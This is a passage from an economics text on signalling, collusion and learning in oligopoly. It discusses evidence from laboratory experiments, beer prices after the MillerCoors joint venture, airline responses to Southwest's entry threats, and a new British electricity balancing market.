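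Subjects evidently worked out how the new payoffs would change entrants' behaviour. Cooper and Kagel matched the data by adding to their model sophisticated players who reason in this way, and whose share grew with experience. In another experiment, however, they rescaled and rearranged the payoff tables without changing the strategic problem, and subjects still lost some of what they had learned. *Learning in Entry Limit Pricing Games* (Cooper, 2008) similarly finds that belief-based learning fits the data if some players can reason to a limited extent about others' dominated strategies, and that equilibrium refinements do poorly.

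The equilibrium predictions that hold in the laboratory are mostly about direction and timing. Ordinary players imitate planted types and stop as the end approaches, and monopolists separate when pooling cannot deter entry. The predictions fail most clearly where the theory relies on one player randomising to keep another indifferent, as with the changed default payoff and the opponents who stay for the whole game. The rise in defaults towards round 8 in the lending table is therefore a better guide to behaviour than the 0.64 chance of a loan.

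## Fitting the model to market data

Market data record what firms did but not what they believed, so an economist has to infer beliefs from actions, using an assumption about what each firm knew.

A firm's actions alone don't identify both its cost and its beliefs. In the one-round duopoly, an output of 8/3 is optimal for firm 1 if its cost is 2 and it expects its rival to produce 8/3, as it does when μ is 1/2. The same output is optimal if firm 1's cost is 2.5 and it is sure its rival has the high cost and expects it to produce 13/6. An economist who assumes the wrong belief will therefore misestimate the cost.

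Because beliefs are hidden, researchers also cannot use the quickest way to estimate a dynamic game, which is to measure how firms act in each state and then search for the costs that make those actions optimal. Sweeting and colleagues point out that this method requires data on every persistent state variable, including beliefs. The alternative is to guess the costs, solve the game, simulate it, and adjust the guess until the simulated prices resemble the real ones.

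### Beer prices after the MillerCoors joint venture

In June 2008, the US Department of Justice allowed Miller and Coors, the second- and third-largest American brewers, to combine their US operations because it expected cost savings to outweigh any loss of competition. Miller and Weinberg report in *How the MillerCoors joint venture changed competition in U.S. brewing* that inflation-adjusted beer prices had been falling for at least seven years before the merger. Afterwards, the prices of Miller Lite and Coors Light rose by about 8 per cent, and the price of Anheuser-Busch's Bud Light rose by nearly as much. Corona and Heineken prices stayed close to their earlier trends. Standard merger theory can explain why the merged firm raised its prices, but it can't easily explain why Anheuser-Busch raised its prices by nearly as much.

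Sweeting and colleagues ask whether the separating price model can explain why beer prices rose after the Miller and Coors joint venture. They use weekly prices of Bud Light, Miller Lite and Coors Light in 45 regional markets from January 2001 to October 2007, when the companies announced the venture. They assume, rather than estimate, that a 1 per cent price rise reduces a brand's sales by 3 per cent, and that 85 per cent of the lost sales go to the other two brands. They then choose the range, persistence and volatility of costs to match six statistics on average prices, the spread of prices, and how each brand's price depends on last week's prices.

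In the best fit, Bud Light's cost lies between $5.25 and $5.86 per 12-pack, and that of the other two between $6.43 and $7.05. The persistence of costs, which largely determines how far signalling raises prices, is harder to pin down. Its estimate is 1.11, with a standard error of 0.44. (A value above 1 is possible because costs cannot leave their range.)

The fitted model also reproduces a feature of the data that Sweeting and colleagues did not use to fit it. Unexpected falls in Bud Light's price tend to be larger than unexpected rises, with a skewness of −0.36 in the data and −0.34 in the model. Under signalling, price responds most to cost when cost is low, so a fall in cost moves the price more than an equal rise. A version of the model with public costs and no signalling gives a skewness of almost zero.

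To predict prices after the merger, Sweeting and colleagues assume that the merger saved Miller and Coors $1.17 per 12-pack, just enough to stop prices rising if costs were public and nobody signalled. The model then predicts a rise of 5.6 per cent for Bud Light and 5.5 per cent for the other two. The actual rises, relative to imported beers, were 4 to 6 per cent. Other demand assumptions and price series give predictions between 3.3 and 9.4 per cent. If the saving were 50 cents smaller, the model predicts that the merged firm's prices would rise by 8.3 per cent, and if it were 50 cents larger, by 2.5 per cent.

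The model also predicts how prices move from week to week. The table compares its predictions with the data and with those of a simple model of collusion, in which costs are public and each firm starts to give its rivals' profits a weight of 0.15 after the merger.

| Change after the merger | Data | Signalling | Simple collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of Bud Light prices | +$0.025 | +$0.167 | +$0.028 |
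| Spread of Miller Lite prices | +$0.017 | +$0.084 | −$0.030 |
| Effect of Bud Light's last price on its next | +0.070 | +0.035 | +0.002 |
| Effect of Miller Lite's last price on Bud Light's next | +0.019 | +0.073 | 0.000 |
| Effect of Bud Light's last price on Miller Lite's next | +0.041 | +0.101 | −0.003 |

The signalling model correctly predicts the direction of every change without using any data from after the merger. It predicts the sizes less well, giving almost seven times the actual increase in the spread of Bud Light prices. The simple collusion model comes close on that increase but does not predict the growing influence of past prices.

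The model's prediction for pass-through, the part of a cost increase that reaches the price, is harder to test. A 60-cent rise in Bud Light's cost should raise its expected price by 40 cents before the merger and by 85 cents after it, but nobody outside the firms sees these costs. Sweeting and colleagues therefore look at trucking distances. They argue that if each brewer's private information is its delivery cost per mile, signalling should raise prices more in distant markets, because private costs vary more there. Domestic beer prices did rise more in distant markets after the merger, while import prices showed no significant change.

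This evidence is weaker than it looks because distance would increase both the range of costs and the size of the weekly shocks to them. In the duopoly example with costs of about $8, increasing both tenfold left the price increase due to signalling at about $2.

### Signalling or collusion

In *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture*, Miller and Weinberg (2017) interpret the same price rises as a sign of coordination. Their earlier draft, *The Market Power Effects of a Merger* (2016), describes the method. They use supermarket data for 39 regions from 2001 to 2011, estimate demand from the 2005 to 2011 data, and allow Anheuser-Busch and MillerCoors to act after the merger as if each received a share of the other's profit. To estimate that share, they assume that unobserved changes in Anheuser-Busch's costs and demand were, on average, the same as those of the importers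 Modelo and Heineken.

The estimated share is 26 per cent. Prices after the merger were 6 to 8 per cent higher than they would have been without coordination, and markups were 17 to 18 per cent higher. Without coordination, Anheuser-Busch's costs would have had to rise 13 per cent to explain Bud Light's price, and the company's public documents show no sign of such an increase.

Miller and Weinberg reject the hypothesis that firms moved from one equilibrium to another in a one-shot pricing game with public costs. Firms in a signalling equilibrium also charge more than that game predicts, so an economist who assumes public costs would mistake signalling for coordination. In their 2016 draft, Miller and Weinberg say they cannot rule out dynamic signalling as an alternative, though they see some support for coordination in company documents. One Anheuser-Busch document describes an aim of the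 company's pricing as "yielding the highest level of followership in the short-term".

Sweeting and colleagues reply that a firm trying to signal clearly could write the same thing. The published parts of the company's pricing plan contain no threats to punish rivals, and nothing in the public record shows that its main elements changed after the merger.

Collusive prices can also rise without a change of plan. *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers* (Miller, Sheu and Weinberg, 2021) models Anheuser-Busch as a leader that announces a markup above the competitive price. The other domestic brewers follow because any cheating would return every region to ordinary competition. The leader can raise the markup only as far as the firm most tempted to cheat will accept. The merger reduced that temptation and so raised the extra markup by an estimated $0.50. The total was $1.20 in 2007 and $1.80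 in 2010. Firms in this model have no private information.

Industry practice makes the signalling explanation less convincing. According to the Department of Justice, the brewers typically announce price increases once a year, in late summer, and Anheuser-Busch usually goes first. In the signalling model, brewers instead adjust prices every week in response to private costs. The data are also supermarket prices, and large brewers are not allowed to sell directly to shops, so some of the weekly movement may come from retailers.

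Signalling and collusion are easiest to tell apart in industries where firms choose quantities, because signalling raises output and collusion lowers it. In price-setting industries both raise prices, and Sweeting and colleagues accept that some collusive model could probably also match the changes in week-to-week price movements. Company documents might help if they showed managers planning punishments, or predicting a rival's next price from its last one.

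A rule requiring firms to publish their costs every week would be a better test. It would remove the reason to signal, so prices should fall if signalling had raised them. Collusion would survive the rule and might become easier. The size of the price rise also helps distinguish signalling from collusion. In the duopoly example, signalling brings the price to about $24.70, while two firms maximising their joint profit would charge $45.20.

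### Fares on routes that Southwest threatened to enter

Signalling can also lower prices, when an incumbent wants to convince a possible entrant that competing with it would be unprofitable. Testing this requires cases where entry became more likely but had not yet happened, and Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found some in the American airline industry. Chicago Booth's *The Threat of Southwest Airlines* gives the example of Philadelphia. When the low-cost airline Southwest began flying there, it already served Jacksonville but did not fly between the two cities. Once Southwest operates at both ends of a route, it is much more likely to start flying that route. Incumbents cut their fares significantly on these threatened routes.

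On some routes, incumbent airlines cut fares by 15 per cent when Southwest threatened to enter. Sweeting, Roberts and Gedge (2020), in *A model of dynamic limit pricing*, explain these cuts with a version of Milgrom and Roberts's limit-pricing model in which the incumbent's cost keeps changing, so the incumbent has to keep signalling for as long as the threat lasts. The calibrated model predicts a pattern of cuts across routes similar to the actual one.

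Such large cuts can make sense because entry is so costly to the incumbent. Suppose an airline earns 100 a quarter on a route, but only 40 after Southwest arrives, and δ is 0.98. The present value of losing 60 in every later quarter is 2,940. A fare cut that costs 5 in profit and could keep Southwest out for good is profitable if it lowers the chance of entry by more than 0.17 percentage points. If the cut could delay entry by only one quarter, it would have to lower the chance by more than 8.5 points.

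An incumbent that expects Southwest to enter a route regardless might cut fares to win loyal customers first, so fare cuts on threatened routes do not by themselves prove signalling. Signalling should produce the largest cuts on routes where Southwest is undecided, because a signal is wasted if entry is either certain or very unlikely. Comparing cuts across routes is therefore more informative than measuring the average cut.

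Airlines also run networks, so a fare on one route can affect how many passengers connect to others. *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (2025) re-examines these threatened routes, taking such effects into account. A model that treats each route as a separate market might misclassify a fare cut meant to protect connecting traffic as signalling.

### Learning in a new electricity market

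The beer and airline models assume that firms know each other's strategies, which is unlikely in a market that has just opened. *Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) studies such a market from its first day. National Grid, which runs Britain's electricity grid, pays power stations to stand ready to adjust their output at short notice, which keeps the system's frequency close to 50 hertz. Until November 2005, it paid a fixed price for this service. From then on, firms set each generating unit's price for the coming month and could see all previous bids.

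The market had 130 generating units, owned by 29 firms. The largest firm, Drax, earned about £1.4 million a month from it. Demand and the set of competitors were fairly stable until the middle of 2009, but prices were not:

| Period | Average price per megawatt-hour | Units changing their bid each month | Typical size of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2005 to February 2007 | rose from £3.1 to £7.2 | 4 in 10 | £1 to £3 |
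| March 2007 to May 2009 | fell to £4.8 | 3 in 10 | about £1 |
| June 2009 to October 2011 | stayed between £4.3 and £5.1 | 3 in 10 | about £0.5 |

Drax's large increases in late 2006 and early 2007 created the peak. Two smaller rivals, Seabank and Barking, then cut their bids sharply and took customers from it. At the end of 2007 Drax raised its bid for two months, long enough for the others to see it and follow. None did, and Drax lowered it again.

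Doraszelski and colleagues first estimate demand. They then estimate costs from the last period, assuming only that firms' errors about their profits average out by then. The average estimated cost is £1.40 per megawatt-hour. With the demand and cost estimates, they can compare how well different rules predict each month's bids.

Under the learning rules, each firm uses past data to estimate how sensitive National Grid is to price, and forecasts rivals' bids from their past bids. If a rival bid £7, £6 and £5 in the last three months, equal weights give a forecast of £6. If each month has twice the weight of the one before, the forecast is £5.57. In the second period, rules that put more weight on recent bids predicted noticeably better than an equilibrium in which firms already knew everything about demand and each other. In the last period, the equilibrium predicted about as well as the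 best learning rules. This is encouraging for equilibrium theory, but the costs come from that same period, so part of the fit is built in.

None of these rules explains the first period well. Some firms experimented, some followed the leader and others left their bids unchanged for months. The rules also assume that a firm ignores the effect of its bid on later profits, which does not fit Drax's two-month experiment. If Drax was trying to lead its rivals to higher prices, it was thinking about what they would learn from its bid.

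Bonatti and colleagues see in the early prices a possible example of equilibrium learning about costs. In their noisy Cournot model, firms start by overproducing to look efficient, so prices begin low and rise as beliefs settle. The rise over the first 16 months fits, as does the eventual approach to an equilibrium with known costs. The rest of the price path does not fit:

- **The peak.** The expected price in the model never rises above its complete-information level. The actual price peaked about 50 per cent above the level it reached two years later.
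- **The spread of bids.** In the model, the gap between efficient and inefficient firms' outputs is widest at an intermediate date. In the market, bids differed most at the start, and some firms entered different bids for their own units. A firm whose strategy depended only on its cost and the public belief would have no reason to do that with identical units.
- **What firms see.** Firms in the model choose outputs that rivals cannot see. Here they set prices that everyone sees, and in that case signalling gives firms a reason to look expensive and so start with high prices.

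Demand shocks could push the price away from its expected path, but Doraszelski and colleagues find no change in demand or supply that would explain a rise and fall lasting more than three years.

### When the economist assumes the wrong information

The beer studies show how much a cost estimate can depend on whether firms are assumed to know each other's costs. The same prices imply a lowest cost for Bud Light of $5.25 if costs are private and firms signal, and $5.41 if costs are public. The difference is larger in Sweeting and colleagues' three-firm example, where firms have an average cost of $8.025 but an analyst who assumed public costs and no signalling would estimate it at $8.73. The analyst would mistake the effect of signalling on prices for higher costs.

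Hara, Ito and Koh (2024) ask what economists can learn without assuming a particular information structure in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games with Unknown Information Structure*. Most empirical dynamic games assume that each firm sees shocks to its own profit but not to its rivals'. Hara and colleagues treat this as the minimum a firm knows and allow any additional information, such as a tip about a rival's plans.

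Testing every possible kind of extra information is not feasible, so Hara and colleagues use a shortcut. They imagine a mediator who knows all the shocks and privately recommends a move to each firm. If every firm does best by following its recommendation, the pattern of moves is what they call a Markov correlated equilibrium. They prove that these patterns are exactly the ones that could arise in a Markov perfect equilibrium under some form of extra information. The economist then keeps every set of profit parameters that could produce the observed choices in such an equilibrium. This usually gives a range instead of a single estimate, which economists call partial identification.

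They apply the method to the opening and closing of Starbucks and Dunkin' shops in the United States. Markets with only one chain show how profitable that chain is alone, and markets with both show how the chains affect each other. Under the standard assumption, Dunkin' appears to benefit from having Starbucks nearby, while Starbucks is unaffected by Dunkin'. Without that assumption, the data are consistent with each chain either helping or hurting the other. The predicted effect of lower entry costs on the number of shops varies widely across this range, which matters for policy.

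The method is also limited for studying learning about rivals, because Hara and colleagues assume that hidden shocks are drawn anew each period and depend on earlier shocks only through what everybody can see. Beyond that public information, past moves reveal nothing about a rival's current shock, so the belief about it never becomes a separate state variable.

### Recovering beliefs without assuming equilibrium

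Another approach drops the assumption that beliefs are correct and estimates them. Aguirregabiria (2020), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, uses variables that affect one firm's costs or revenue but have no direct effect on its rivals' profits, such as the price of an input that only that firm uses. A rival that responds to such a variable must expect it to change the firm's behavior.

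For example, suppose a visible tax raises firm 2's cost by 0.6 in the duopoly. In equilibrium, firm 2 would cut its output by 0.4 and firm 1 would produce 0.2 more. If firm 1 instead produces only 0.05 more, it must have expected a cut of only 0.1, because its best output rises by half a unit for each unit it expects firm 2 to cut. If firm 2 foresaw firm 1's small increase, it would cut its output by 0.325, so firm 1 underestimated its rival's response. We can calculate how firm 1's forecast changed but not its level, because firm 1's own cost is still unknown.

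This method recovers a forecast of a rival's action, like the forecasts that subjects gave in the laboratory. Turning that forecast into a belief μ about the rival's type requires a further assumption about how each type behaves. Aguirregabiria also assumes that each firm's private information only adds a term to its marginal profit, which allows a private unit cost but not a private estimate of the slope of demand. Dynamic games need different conditions because a change in firm 2's cost may also affect what firm 1 expects in later rounds.

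Aguirregabiria lists several markets where researchers have found biased beliefs, including American telecommunications and British electricity after deregulation, the Texas electricity market, liquor sales in Washington State, and the early years of fast-food restaurants in Britain. Most of these markets were new or had just had their rules changed, so firms had little past behaviour to learn from.
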